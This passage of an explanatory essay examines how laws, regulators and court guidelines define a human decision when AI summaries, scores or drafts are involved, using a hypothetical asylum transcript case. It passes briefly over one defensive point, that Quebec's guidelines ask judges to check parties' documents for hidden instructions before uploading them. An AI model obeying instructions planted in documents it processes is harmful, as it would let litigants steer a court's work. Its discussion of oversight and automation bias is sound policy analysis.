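# What counts as a human decision made without AI assistance, and how to test its independence from machine summaries

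## What the requirement says and where AI can enter a decision

Laws, court guidelines and professional rules increasingly require a person, not an artificial intelligence (AI) system, to make certain decisions, such as asylum rulings, refusals of medical insurance, court judgments and reviews of scientific papers. Policymakers often call this a "human in the loop". The rules differ on how much of the preceding work a machine may do, and many do not specify whether the person may first read a machine-written summary. This matters because someone who reads only the summary may approve it without making their own judgment.

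In a hypothetical case, an official must grant or refuse a claim for asylum. The evidence is a 60-page transcript of an interview with the claimant. On page 12 she says the police arrested her in March, and on page 30 she says May. On page 41 she explains that they arrested her twice. An AI system offers the official a one-page summary, which lists the two dates as an inconsistency and omits the explanation.

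The transcript is the record, the full material on which the decision should rest. The single page is a machine summary, new text that an AI system writes to stand in for part or all of a record. The official is the decider, the person the rule makes responsible for the decision.

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, runs a tool that does much the same. Asylum Case Summarisation uses a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, to condense interview transcripts that can run to 50 pages or more. *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (Home Office, 2025) reports that officials who had the tool in 2024 pilots reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average than a comparison group, a saving of 32%. Specialists checked every summary before any official used it and withdrew 9% for inaccuracies or missing information. The rest had no references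 to the transcript, and some officials said they saved little time as a result. The tool was operational by 27 April 2026, according to *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament.

### Where AI can enter

AI can affect a decision before the official opens the file. Software may sort claims into queues or select the pages of a long transcript that seem relevant. If it selects 20 of the 60 pages and leaves out page 41, which contains the claimant's explanation, the official never sees it, even though everything he does read is in her own words. He no longer decides which pages are worth reading, and nothing in the file shows that any were left out.

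A summary gives him a shortened version of the whole case. He loses the claimant's phrasing, the questions that prompted her answers and whatever else the system left out, and he no longer decides which passages are important. If he then reads the transcript, he can still find page 41, but he will already expect an inconsistency when he gets there.

A recommendation goes further because it supplies an outcome, such as "refuse, account not credible" or a credibility score of 3 out of 10. Even if the official has all 60 pages in front of him, he no longer forms a view from the evidence alone, because his task is now to agree or disagree with an answer.

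AI can also write the reasons after the official has chosen the outcome. The official has still seen and weighed everything, but no longer has to put the argument into words, and people sometimes discover that an argument is weak only when they try to write it down. But if the system drafts a refusal before the official has decided, it has in effect recommended refusal.

Checking the draft is the least intrusive use of AI. The official reads the case, decides and writes, and the system then checks his text for missing facts or wrong citations. He may lose the habit of rereading his own work closely, but little else. The check can still change the outcome, for instance by flagging that other officials refused similar claims.

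Governments already classify AI tools along roughly these lines, and they treat some summaries differently from others. Canada's federal government sets requirements, including a published impact assessment, for systems that make or support administrative decisions. Its *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* says that a system partially automates a decision if it summarizes client information for the officer who determines eligibility, even if the officer makes the final decision. Summarizing an unclassified news article for colleagues falls outside the directive.

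Article 6(3) of the EU's AI Act exempts certain systems from the strictly regulated "high-risk" class, including those that perform "a preparatory task to an assessment". A one-page summary might well qualify. However, the law firm Cuatrecasas reports that the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) call for a narrow reading, and that a tool loses the exemption if it belongs to a larger system whose joint outputs materially influence an individual decision. Another exemption covers tools that check decisions against earlier patterns. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that such a tool must not be meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.

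### What the wordings leave open

Rules on human decisions use a handful of wordings, and most of them close very few of these points of entry.

| Wording | Choosing pages | Summarizing | Recommending | Drafting reasons | Checking the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not solely automated | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| A human makes the final decision | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |
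| Independent judgment | Open | Open | Open, but not as the sole basis | Open | Open |
| Independent corroboration | Open, but the decider must also gather evidence | Open | Open as an aid | Open | Open |
| No AI for named tasks | Open unless named | Open unless named | Open unless named | Open unless named | Open unless named |
| No AI use | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed |

The phrase "solely automated" comes from data-protection law, where the human part must amount to more than "just a token gesture", according to European guidelines quoted in Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026). The law firm Burges Salmon reports that the British test is whether there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". In the transcript case, the outcome then depends on what the official does with the material he receives, all of which software may have selected, condensed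 and ranked. Several American bills bar businesses from "solely relying" on AI. Khan's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?* (2026) surveyed this legislation and warned that under the leanest versions "even a cursory review can become an escape clause".

Canada has the plainest example of a rule about who makes the final decision. For decisions with high or very high impact, the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* reads, "The final decision must be made by a human." It also requires human intervention at specific points during the process, but does not state what the human must have read before deciding. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of amendments, kept the sentence and added that humans review the system's decisions or recommendations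 for accuracy and appropriateness. The government amended the directive on June 24, 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*.

An early version of an Arizona health insurance bill prohibited using AI to deny a claim on any ground involving medical judgment, according to a legislative summary from the Arizona House of Representatives. The signed version, effective July 1, 2026 according to the House's summary, instead requires an insurer's medical director to review each denial individually. Under the Arizona Legislature's text, the director must exercise "independent medical judgment" and "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source".

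The section on claims does not mention AI, so it covers a nurse's recommendation as much as a computer's. It is not clear that a summary counts as a recommendation. A director who reviews a denial appears to have a proposed denial in front of him already.

One of the stricter variants Khan describes is a 2026 California employment bill. It would let employers use algorithmic recommendations only as an aid, and would require a human reviewer to corroborate them independently and compile his own evidence. Under a similar rule, our official could not rely on the summary alone, because he would need other evidence to test it against.

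Bans vary just as much in what they cover. A 2025 Texas law prohibits the use of algorithms in denying healthcare benefits, while an Illinois bill lists the nursing tasks that AI may not perform, including assessments, care plans and discharge decisions. It is unclear whether a ban on using AI to deny a claim covers a doctor who denies it after reading an AI summary. Only a ban on all AI use, which some peer-review organizers impose, clearly rules out reading the summary.

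### Authority, text and assessment

The wordings conflate three questions that can have different answers: who had the authority to decide, who wrote the text, and whose assessment settled the outcome. Suppose the official reads all 60 pages, accepts the explanation on page 41, decides to grant the claim and has the system write the letter. He used his own authority and assessment, although the machine wrote the text. Now suppose he reads only the summary, takes the two dates for a contradiction and writes a refusal himself. The claim still failed because the system left page 41 out of the summary.

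A rule about the final decision concerns authority, while a ban on machine-written text concerns authorship. A requirement for "independent judgment" concerns the assessment, which is the hardest part for an outsider to observe. Some decisions involve no assessment. For example, the Canadian guide exempts a system that applies an age limit of 18 already set by regulation, because the system doesn't replace anyone's judgment.

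The two sides of the argument over the British asylum tool address different questions without separating them. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, object on assessment. The summarizer and a companion tool for searching country policy write the text that a caseworker reads before deciding, and they argue that human sign-off does not address this. Norris replies on authority that nobody can use the summarizer to decide a claim, and adds that officials must read all the evidence before deciding. Alsherif and Deen also state that caseworkers have no duty to verify AI outputs against the original material. That statement and the reading requirement can both be true, since an official may read the whole transcript without checking the summary against it.

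*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that a person can remain responsible for the final decision while the AI system redistributes attention and confidence in ways that shape the judgment. Having authority over a decision without assessing it also exposes a person to blame. Khan cites the researcher Madeleine Elish, who coined the term "moral crumple zone" for workers who absorb the blame when a system fails.

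### Independence from a summary

Independence from a summary is the degree to which the same decider, with the same record, would reach the same decision if he had no summary or had one in different words. Our official refused the claim after reading a summary that omitted page 41. If he would also have refused with the transcript alone and with a summary that mentioned both arrests, his decision was independent of the summary even though he read it. If one more sentence in the summary would have led him to grant the claim, his decision depended on the summary, however free he was to disagree with it. Across many claims, independence is the share of decisions that would stay the same, allowing for officials who would decide the same file differently on another day anyway.

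Officials can lose independence without noticing or caring. Rubber-stamping means approving a machine output without weighing whether it is right. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes a warning that people drift into it when they lack the "time, context or skills" to decide properly. Automation bias is the tendency toward "automatically relying or over-relying on the output" of a machine, in the words of the AI Act's Article 14, quoted in *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026). An official with this bias may weigh the summary but give it too much credit. Anchoring happens when the first information a person receives pulls their later judgment toward it. It doesn't depend on trust in machines, so a colleague's handwritten note could have the same effect.

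These effects may not be large in every setting. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews research on judges who receive computer-generated risk scores and finds no evidence of over-reliance so far. The first randomized field trial, with a sample of 1,891, produced a null result. These findings may not apply to summaries, because a summary can replace the case file, while a risk score only accompanies it.

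Whether a decision is independent of a machine summary is a separate question from whether it is correct. An official who skims the transcript, misses the two arrests on page 41 and would refuse the claim whatever the summary contained has made an independent decision, but a bad one. Another official who skims the same transcript reaches the right decision by depending on her summary: it mentions the arrests, so she turns back to page 41 and grants the claim.

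Showing that decisions are accurate therefore does not show that they are independent. When the Home Office checked a sample of pilot decisions, a similar proportion passed quality review with and without the tool. In interviews, no official thought the summary had influenced a decision. The review is evidence of whether the decisions were sound, and the interviews are evidence of what officials believed about themselves, but neither establishes what the same official would have decided without the summary.

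### Five views of the requirement

One view, found in data-protection law, is that a decision is human if a person can change the outcome and does so when the case calls for it. Another, common in court guidelines, is that AI may prepare a case but only a person may weigh it. A stricter view, held by some in peer review, is that AI may not take part at any step. Others mainly want the person to reach a judgment before seeing any machine output. Sceptics of all these approaches believe that no rule on individual decision-makers can secure human judgment.

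## The view that a decision is human if a person can and does change the outcome

Data-protection law lets AI help at every stage of a decision, as long as a person has the authority, competence and information to change the result and really considers whether to do so. People who hold this view care about who controls the outcome. They care whether that person worked from raw evidence, a score or a machine summary only if the source weakens the person's control.

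The case for this view is clearest from the claimant's side. Suppose an asylum official uses no software, but his department has told him to refuse every claimant who gives two conflicting dates. A colleague reads a machine summary first, but she may grant any claim and checks the transcript when something looks odd. A claimant who explains the conflict on page 41 of the transcript would be better off with the colleague. Banning AI wouldn't help her if she got the first official, who can read her explanation but can't act on it.

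The person must be able to change the outcome and must do so when a case calls for it. An official who agrees with 50 sound recommendations in a row may have met both conditions, so a low override rate (the share of cases in which he departs from the machine output) proves little by itself.

This view also lets organizations keep the benefits of the software. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data-protection regulator, expects the software to make decisions more consistent, and quicker where there is a lot of information to analyse (*What is ADM?*, 2026; ADM stands for automated decision-making). The test also works for machines much simpler than a language model. In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. The ICO accepts that the manager made that decision.

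### Article 22 and its British replacement

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing of their personal data and have a legal or similarly significant effect on them. It has three exceptions, for contracts, legal obligations and consent. Organizations that rely on an exception must still protect the person, and two of the three explicitly require a chance to contest the decision with a human, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026).

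In August 2026, the Dutch data-protection authority imposed the fine mentioned in that title. Uber had automatically suspended drivers who had low customer ratings or were suspected of fraud, and permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. Uber has appealed. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* reports that 171 people had complained and that no human assessment took place. The case therefore appears to show little about how much human attention would have been enough.

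That question arises when someone does look at the machine's output and approves it. Guidance from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, says the reviewer must have "the appropriate authority and capability to change the decision". The ICO quoted this guidance while still working on its own approach.

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (DUAA) replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive regime that relies on safeguards.

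Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there was no meaningful human involvement in it. If there was, Articles 22A to 22D don't apply. An organization can usually make a significant decision that is solely automated, but it must provide the four safeguards set out in the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026). It must tell the person affected about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

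Tighter limits apply to "special category" data, which includes information about health, religion, ethnic origin and political opinions. An asylum claim almost always contains some. To automate a significant decision using such data, an organization needs either the person's explicit consent, or a substantial public interest combined with a contract or legal authority.

This gives organizations an incentive to show meaningful human involvement, because doing so exempts them from the safeguards. The protection a claimant gets therefore depends heavily on what "meaningful" means. If a quick look at a summary were enough, she would lose her specific right to a human review because an official had spent a minute on her case.

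### What the ICO means by meaningful

The ICO published a draft interpretation, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), on 31 March 2026. Under this draft, a reviewer should assess the decision when her assessment can still affect the outcome, and she should have the discretion and authority to change it. She also needs enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks, and should consider the relevant data and factors on which the decision was based.

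The ICO expects reviewers to apply these criteria to every decision about a person. Checking a sample isn't enough, because the decisions outside it have no human involvement. The organization should also record how the human took part.

The person must also step in before the organization applies the decision, while they can still change it. Designing the system does not count as stepping in, because designers finish their work long before anyone decides a real case. Entering the data does not count either if the system then does the rest. Organizations must also consider how far a decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics or behaviour, because human reviewers often struggle to explain or challenge a complex profile.

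During the Home Office pilots of the British asylum tool, specialists checked the summaries and made them more reliable, but had no say in whether to grant a claim. Under the ICO's criteria, their work would not count as human involvement in the decision, so the official would have to provide that involvement.

The guidance appears not to have been final by mid-November 2026. The consultation ran from 31 March to 29 May (ICO, 2026). The ICO's *Technology* page, which lists work in progress, later showed the guidance still being drafted, with a final version due in winter 2026. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* had expected it in the summer. On 13 November, the ICO's report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still listed "forthcoming AI and ADM guidance products" among the regulator's next steps. By then the Information Commission had taken over the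 ICO's functions, as DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026) announced on 30 September, though its publications still carry the old initials.

The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says the previous guidance stays available until the final version appears. The new text will also inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Mondaq does not expect the code to take effect before 2027, but once it does, courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases. A loose definition of "meaningful" in the guidance could therefore carry over into the code and affect court decisions.

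### Recruiters who thought they were deciding

The ICO published a report on automated recruitment on the day it released the draft. It had engaged with more than 30 employers, all volunteers, between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*. Many used tools with an algorithm that analyses written applications or skills tests and gives each candidate a "fit" score based on the qualities the recruiter wants, such as adaptability.

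Most of the employers believed that these tools only supported decisions. They argued that human involvement was meaningful because they generally required hiring managers to review the scores on a dashboard and select candidates by hand. *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the ICO's report, reaches the opposite conclusion. Employers could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications, and the ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to review the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates.

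In a case study in the chapter, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green and gives the manager a copy of every answer. She was trained to review all the scores, but she concentrates on the greens, reads some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO regards the red rejections as solely automated, even though she clicked the button and had every answer available.

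The same manager can thus make a human decision about one applicant and an automated one about another for the same job. A person has weighed the answers of the applicant who advances, but not those of the rejected applicant, who has more reason to complain. An employer cannot prove that the whole process is human by showing how carefully it considered the people it hired.

By contrast, the ICO accepts a process in which the recruiter reviews all the scores, profiles and answers, can also consult CVs, and then decides whether each candidate progresses. Employers who don't want to do this may instead automate the decision openly and provide the safeguards.

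The findings come from volunteers, who may not be typical, and they describe what managers were likely to skip but don't include a count of unopened answers. Employers with worse habits had less reason to volunteer, so the problem may well be more common elsewhere. The chapter also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 British recruitment and HR staff said they automated rejections entirely.

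The employers' mistake also casts doubt on figures suggesting that automated decisions are rare. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, reports that only 1% of British businesses said they used automated decision-making in 2024. It notes that many organizations call their systems "decision support" and infers that true automation is uncommon because people remain involved. But the recruiters also used that label, and the ICO found that it was often wrong. The assessment also cites research on AI adoption in which 84% of organizations said they checked automated outputs and 67% said they did so significantly. These figures are self-reported, and the recruiters would probably also have said that they checked their systems' outputs.

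### When the machine output is itself the decision

The ICO's case study concerns a manager who rubber-stamps a score. The EU Court of Justice considered an earlier step, the calculation of the score, in its December 2023 SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely a person is to repay a debt. A lender refused a woman credit after receiving her score. When she sought information from SCHUFA, the agency maintained that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision.

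The Court held that SCHUFA makes an automated decision when it calculates a score, if the lender "draws strongly" on that score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. If calculating the score had not counted as a decision, Article 22 might not have applied at all, because SCHUFA would have decided nothing and the lender could have pointed to the employee who handled the application.

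The same reasoning may apply to a summary, even though a summary states no result. SCHUFA's score was not itself a loan refusal either. The Court considered how strongly the lender relied on the score, and an official can rely just as strongly on a page of text. The Court also worried about a gap in protection if only the last formal step counted. The gap is just as large when an official signs a refusal that follows from a summary's account of the evidence.

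The ICO's draft leaves some room for this argument. It defines a decision broadly, as a conclusion or outcome that someone or something reaches after consideration or analysis and that may influence actions or engage a person's rights. "The claimant's dates are inconsistent" fits that definition fairly well. The ICO says that using AI to summarize a meeting is mostly outside the rules because such a summary is unlikely to have a legal or similarly significant effect, but that reason doesn't apply to a summary of an asylum interview.

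There are also good arguments for treating summaries differently from the SCHUFA score. A lender can follow a score without reading anything else, but an official who reads a neutral summary still has to work out what the facts mean for the claim. The score was also profiling, and many summaries are not. The British definition of profiling covers the automated evaluation of personal aspects, including "reliability". A summary that reports that the claimant mentioned March on page 12, May on page 30 and two arrests on page 41 only condenses what she said, but one that lists the dates under "inconsistencies" arguably evaluates her reliability.

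The SCHUFA reasoning could therefore plausibly apply to a summary that contains a finding of this kind, if officials nearly always follow it. It would be much harder to apply to a summary that makes no finding but leaves out page 41. This is a weakness in the approach, because the omission can decide the claim just as firmly and is harder for the official to notice. It would also be difficult to prove that officials rely heavily on the summary. A high refusal rate for claims with an "inconsistency" in the summary would not prove it, because officials may refuse those claims when the inconsistencies are real.

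The ruling came after Britain left the EU, so it does not bind British courts, but they may take it into account. The British regulator has taken a similar approach to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision. According to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), the regulator's October 2026 position is that organizations must assess the whole workflow, and that a person who steps in at a single stage may not be meaningfully involved if machines decide the rest. If one program selects the pages, another summarizes them and a third drafts a refusal, an official's approval at the end might not count as meaningful involvement.

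From 10 December 2026, organizations in Australia must disclose in their privacy policies when they use a computer program to "make or inform" certain decisions, as Holding Redlich's *OAIC Guidance And How Private Sector Organisations Can Prepare* (2026) explains. Because the rule covers programs that inform decisions, it avoids the question of whether a summary is itself a decision. The program must be substantially and directly related to a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or interests. A program that is a key factor in a human's decision can be related closely enough, so one that produced a summary on which an official relied heavily would probably qualify. But the rule requires only disclosure, so it does not guarantee anyone a human decision.

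### A clinician's own judgment

American health-insurance laws focus on the professional who makes the decision. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, lets insurers use AI to review treatment requests, but the software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may determine medical necessity. They must do so by "reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances.

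Arizona's law, HB 2175, focuses on the quality of the medical director's "independent medical judgment", while California's law comes closer to specifying a record.

| Rule | Decisions covered | The person's part | Material the person must consider |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Enough that the decision is not solely automated | Not specified in the article |
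| UK Article 22A | The same | Meaningful involvement | Not specified in the article; the ICO's draft adds "relevant data and factors" |
| California SB 1120 | Denials, delays and changes based on medical necessity | A competent clinician makes the determination | Provider's recommendation, clinical history, individual circumstances |
| Arizona HB 2175 | Denials that the medical director must review | Individual review and independent medical judgment | Not specified, but recommendations alone are not enough |

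The American laws also protect people only against unfavourable decisions. An insurer's software may approve a treatment without a doctor, and few patients would object. Britain's data-protection rule for law enforcement is similar. It uses the same test of meaningful human involvement, but *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), part of the Data Protection Act, counts a decision as significant only if it affects the person adversely. Such a rule reserves human effort for cases where a mistake does most harm to the individual. It would not catch a machine that wrongly approves claims. Those errors may matter to an insurer or a government, but applicants rarely complain about them.

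Even California's wording does not settle whether a doctor who carefully reads an AI summary of a patient's clinical history has reviewed the history or only a description of it. The history may run to hundreds of pages, and an insurer could give its doctor such a summary. She has the qualifications and authority that the law requires, and she may give the case serious thought, but she cannot notice a test result that the summary omits.

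### Whether the decider has read the record

The main objection to this view is that it focuses on a person's power over the output and much less on what he has read. The official who has only the one-page asylum summary may have full authority to grant the claim. He may be well trained, know that language models make mistakes and spend 20 minutes thinking about the two dates. If he then refuses the claim, he has used his power in good faith, but his decision still depended on what the summary left out.

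He would still meet most of the ICO's criteria, because he acted at the right time, could influence the outcome, had authority and understood the system's limits. Only the expectation that he consider "the relevant data and factors on which the decision was based" concerns what he read, and it is ambiguous. If it refers to the claimant's evidence, he should have read the transcript. If the decision was based on the summary, an employer could argue that the summary was the relevant data and that he considered all of it.

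Regulators have a reasonable answer, spread over several documents. European and earlier British guidance expected reviewers to consider "all available input data", according to Mondaq's *ICO blogs on meaningfulness of human involvement in AI systems*. For a summarizer, the input data is the transcript, so the employer's argument fails under that wording. The ICO also warned organizations that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019).

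The ICO is most explicit in its draft on safeguards, where it tells organizations to give the human reviewer "all relevant data and original facts" that the system used. The reviewer must consider the data along with any new evidence from the person affected. An official who followed this guidance would have the transcript and would have to consider it.

However, that instruction applies to human intervention, which is the review a person can request after a solely automated decision. The ICO distinguishes this from human involvement, which happens before the decision and determines whether the person has a right to request that review. The ICO's clearest instruction about original facts is therefore written for the later stage, while an official making the initial decision has only the vaguer reference to relevant data. The simplest fix would be to use the same wording for both stages.

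The recruitment findings are better evidence that the ICO cares whether the reviewer reads the source material. The manager in the case study had every candidate's answers, and the ICO still concluded that she had rubber-stamped the red rejections because she only glanced at those candidates. By the same logic, an official who has the transcript but never opens it should fail the test. But the manager's neglect was easy to see because she gave low scorers less attention than high scorers. An official who reads every summary with equal care and opens no transcripts would show no such pattern, and the ICO has not given an example of that kind.

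A department can close the gap with its own rule, as the Home Office has by telling asylum officials to read all the evidence before they decide, but it then has to know whether officials follow the rule. In its draft, the ICO asks organizations to record how a human was involved, but the criteria do not specify that the record should show which documents the person opened. A log with only the official's name, the time and the word "approved" could look the same whether he read 60 pages or one.

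## The view that AI may prepare a case but only a person may weigh it

Courts usually divide the work by task. Software may sort documents, find a passage or correct a judge's spelling, but only the judge may assess the evidence, apply the law and decide who wins. This is stricter than data-protection law in one respect. An official who receives a credibility score may well satisfy a data regulator if they are free to reject it, but Canada's judicial guidelines rule out using AI to assess credibility even if the judge can ignore the result.

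Long before AI, judges relied on clerks for research and notes, on the understanding that the judge makes the decision. In 2024 the Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees the country's federally appointed judges, extended that understanding to software. Judges may delegate proofreading and dictation, but no judge may delegate decision-making authority, "whether to a law clerk, administrative assistant, or computer program", as quoted in Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence In Public Decision-making*.

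The practical argument for this view is that judges have limited time and should spend it on the parts of a case that need them. Michael Lee, an Australian federal judge, made roughly this argument when he ordered the parties in a class action involving McDonald's to look into using AI on a very large body of documents, according to ITWeb. A litigant has much more reason to care who decided whether to believe her than who put the file in date order, because she can hold a judge, but not a program, to account for that decision.

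### Why summaries are hard to classify

Suppose the asylum claimant appeals against her refusal, and a judge receives the same 60-page transcript. Software that puts her documents in date order is clearly preparing the case, whereas rating her as unbelievable is clearly weighing it. A one-page summary is harder to place. It has to leave out nearly everything she said, and leaving out her explanation on page 41 means judging that evidence unimportant, even if the summary contains no explicit judgment.

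How much weighing a summary involves depends on what it condenses and by how much. Summarizing a list of hearing dates involves little. Summarizing lawyers' written arguments involves somewhat more, but the lawyers have already put their main points in order and will probably complain if the judge overlooks one. Testimony is the hardest material, because people answer questions in whatever order they are asked, and a remark that settles the case may be two lines near the end, with nothing to mark it as important.

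### Quebec's descriptive summaries

On 4 September 2026, Quebec's judges received common recommendations on generative AI, the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*. The heads of all four of the province's courts signed the document. In March, the newspaper La Presse had reported that a Quebec decision cited case law that did not exist. According to Global News, this helped create a sense of urgency among the judges.

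The courts advise judges not to use AI to analyse facts, assess evidence or credibility, determine the outcome or draft the reasons. They also rule out any use that in effect interprets the relevance of facts. On that wording alone, our judge could not use the one-page summary, because leaving out page 41 amounts to treating it as irrelevant. But the guidelines also allow AI to produce a "strictly descriptive" summary of a document or even a witness's testimony, as long as it contains no assessment, interpretation or conclusion.

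The courts reconcile these positions by distinguishing two kinds of selection. Descriptive selection reproduces who said or wrote what, and in what order, so that a reader can check it against the source. Normative selection determines what is relevant, decisive or credible, and only the judge may do it.

The distinction between descriptive and normative statements works well for the sentences a summary contains. "On page 12 the claimant said the police arrested her in March" is descriptive, while "The claimant gave inconsistent dates" is normative. But the distinction works badly for omissions. If a summary reports only the two dates, the judge can check every sentence against the source and still miss relevant material on page 41.

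The courts could reply that leaving out page 41 was normative selection, so this summary broke the rule. That seems right, but almost every summary would break the rule for the same reason, because shortening a source means treating the omitted parts as less important. A tool could comply fully by restating the whole transcript in order, but this would save the judge very little time.

Dmitry Shniger, a Toronto lawyer, also considers the distinction unworkable, but for a different reason. He agrees that judges should not delegate their decisions. In *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (Canadian Lawyer, 2026), he argues that summarizing without judging what matters wastes AI's main strength, which is pointing out inconsistencies.

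The asylum case gives some support to both sides. The system pointed out an inconsistency and was wrong to do so. But a tool that flagged the two dates and listed every page on which the claimant discussed an arrest would have led the judge straight to the claimant's explanation. That tool would have been more useful than a neutral summary and probably safer, even though it would have done more of what the guidelines discourage.

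Shniger also doubts that the guidelines leave judges much to summarize. Judges should check the parties' documents for hidden instructions before uploading them, and should not give an AI tool draft judgments, notes on pending cases or legally protected information. An annex acknowledges that very little material connected with a judge's deliberations falls outside these categories. Permission to summarize testimony may therefore matter little until the courts have a secure tool of their own, which they say is not yet available. The Superior Court has, however, run a pilot with custom-built tools. Law Times' *Ontario judges weigh AI's risks and rewards in the courts* reports that 84% of the participating judges found AI compatible with the judicial function. This shows that they were comfortable with the tools, but not whether the tools changed their decisions.

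### The Canadian Judicial Council's three categories

The Canadian Judicial Council published the second edition of its guidelines on 20 October 2026. They also apply to the judges of Quebec's Superior Court and Court of Appeal, who now have two sets to consult. Droit-inc's *IA : le Conseil canadien de la magistrature trace la ligne rouge* (2026) reports that the main change from 2024 is that the guidelines now divide judges' uses of AI into three categories.

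| Category | Examples | What the judge must do |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted | Administrative and drafting help, organizing documents, chronologies of undisputed facts, summaries, improving the form of the judge's own text | Check summaries afterwards |
| High-risk and therefore limited | Spotting inconsistencies in the evidence, identifying ranges of sentences or damages, translating preliminary reasons | Verify independently |
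| Prohibited | Putting court documents into tools outside the court's control, settling questions of law or fact, assessing credibility, exercising discretion, deciding guilt or sentence | Not use AI |

The two sets of guidelines differ less than their tone suggests. Both allow AI summaries and require the judge to check them, and neither lets AI decide a case or assess credibility. The Quebec courts state that they do not encourage judges to adopt AI, while the Council wants judges to use it within limits, as Mach (2026) explains in *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*. The main difference over summaries is that Quebec restricts what they may contain, while the Council appears to rely more on the judge's check.

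They differ more clearly on inconsistencies. The annex to the Quebec guidelines advises judges not to instruct a tool to assess the coherence of evidence. The Council allows AI to look for inconsistencies, but classes this as high-risk. But a system may find them without being asked. If our judge requests a summary and receives a page with the two dates under the heading "inconsistencies", a permitted request has produced a high-risk answer. He can't tell how carefully he is supposed to verify the page until he has read it, and by then he has seen the alleged inconsistency.

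Both bodies handle chronologies better than summaries. The Quebec courts let AI arrange facts that the judge has already identified, and the Council limits chronologies to undisputed facts. In each case, people settle which facts count before the software orders them. Judges could treat summaries the same way, by marking the passages that matter and having the tool condense only those. They would have to read the transcript first, so the tool would save them writing time but not reading time.

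### What a check can catch

A judge can check a summary for false statements or for omissions, and checking for omissions takes far longer. To find false statements, our judge compares each sentence of the summary with the passage it describes, which might take ten minutes. To find omissions, he has to read all 60 pages. An instruction to check the summary could mean either. The Quebec courts ask the judge to return to his notes, the recording, the transcript or the source document, and they warn that verification can cancel out the apparent gain in efficiency. They don't explicitly tell him to look for omissions.

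A judge who heard the witness in person has some protection against omissions in a summary, because he may remember her explaining that there were two arrests. A judge who decides on paper has no such memory, so omissions are probably most dangerous in cases decided without a hearing, where summaries are also most convenient.

Some courts limit which AI summaries their staff may use, instead of relying on a person to check them. According to Canadian Lawyer's *How Canada’s courts are regulating, using, and evaluating generative AI*, one Canadian court lets law clerks use the AI summaries of past cases on CanLII, a free legal database, to find their way around a decision, but not cite them. This use is fairly safe because the decision is public, other lawyers have read it, and the clerk ends up reading the original. These safeguards are missing when AI summarizes a witness's transcript in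 a pending case.

### Whether the judge should tell anyone

The Council does not generally expect individual judges to disclose that they used AI. Mach reports that the Council compares AI to other help that judges don't announce, such as law clerks, legal researchers, translation software and spell checkers. Courts as institutions should instead be ready to explain which tools they use, how they evaluated them and what safeguards apply.

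A summarizer is more like a clerk than a spelling checker, because it chooses which facts the judge sees. But a judge can ask his clerk why page 41 is missing from her note and get an answer based on what she was thinking. A clerk's blind spots also affect only the judges she works for, while a tool that tends to miss late explanations would tend to miss them for every judge who used it.

A court could partly address this problem by testing its summarizer and publishing the results. Outsiders could then learn that the summarizer often drops late explanations, but not that it dropped this claimant's. She and her lawyer are most likely to spot the omission, but under the Council's approach they will usually have no reason to look for one.

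### The judge in VP Evans

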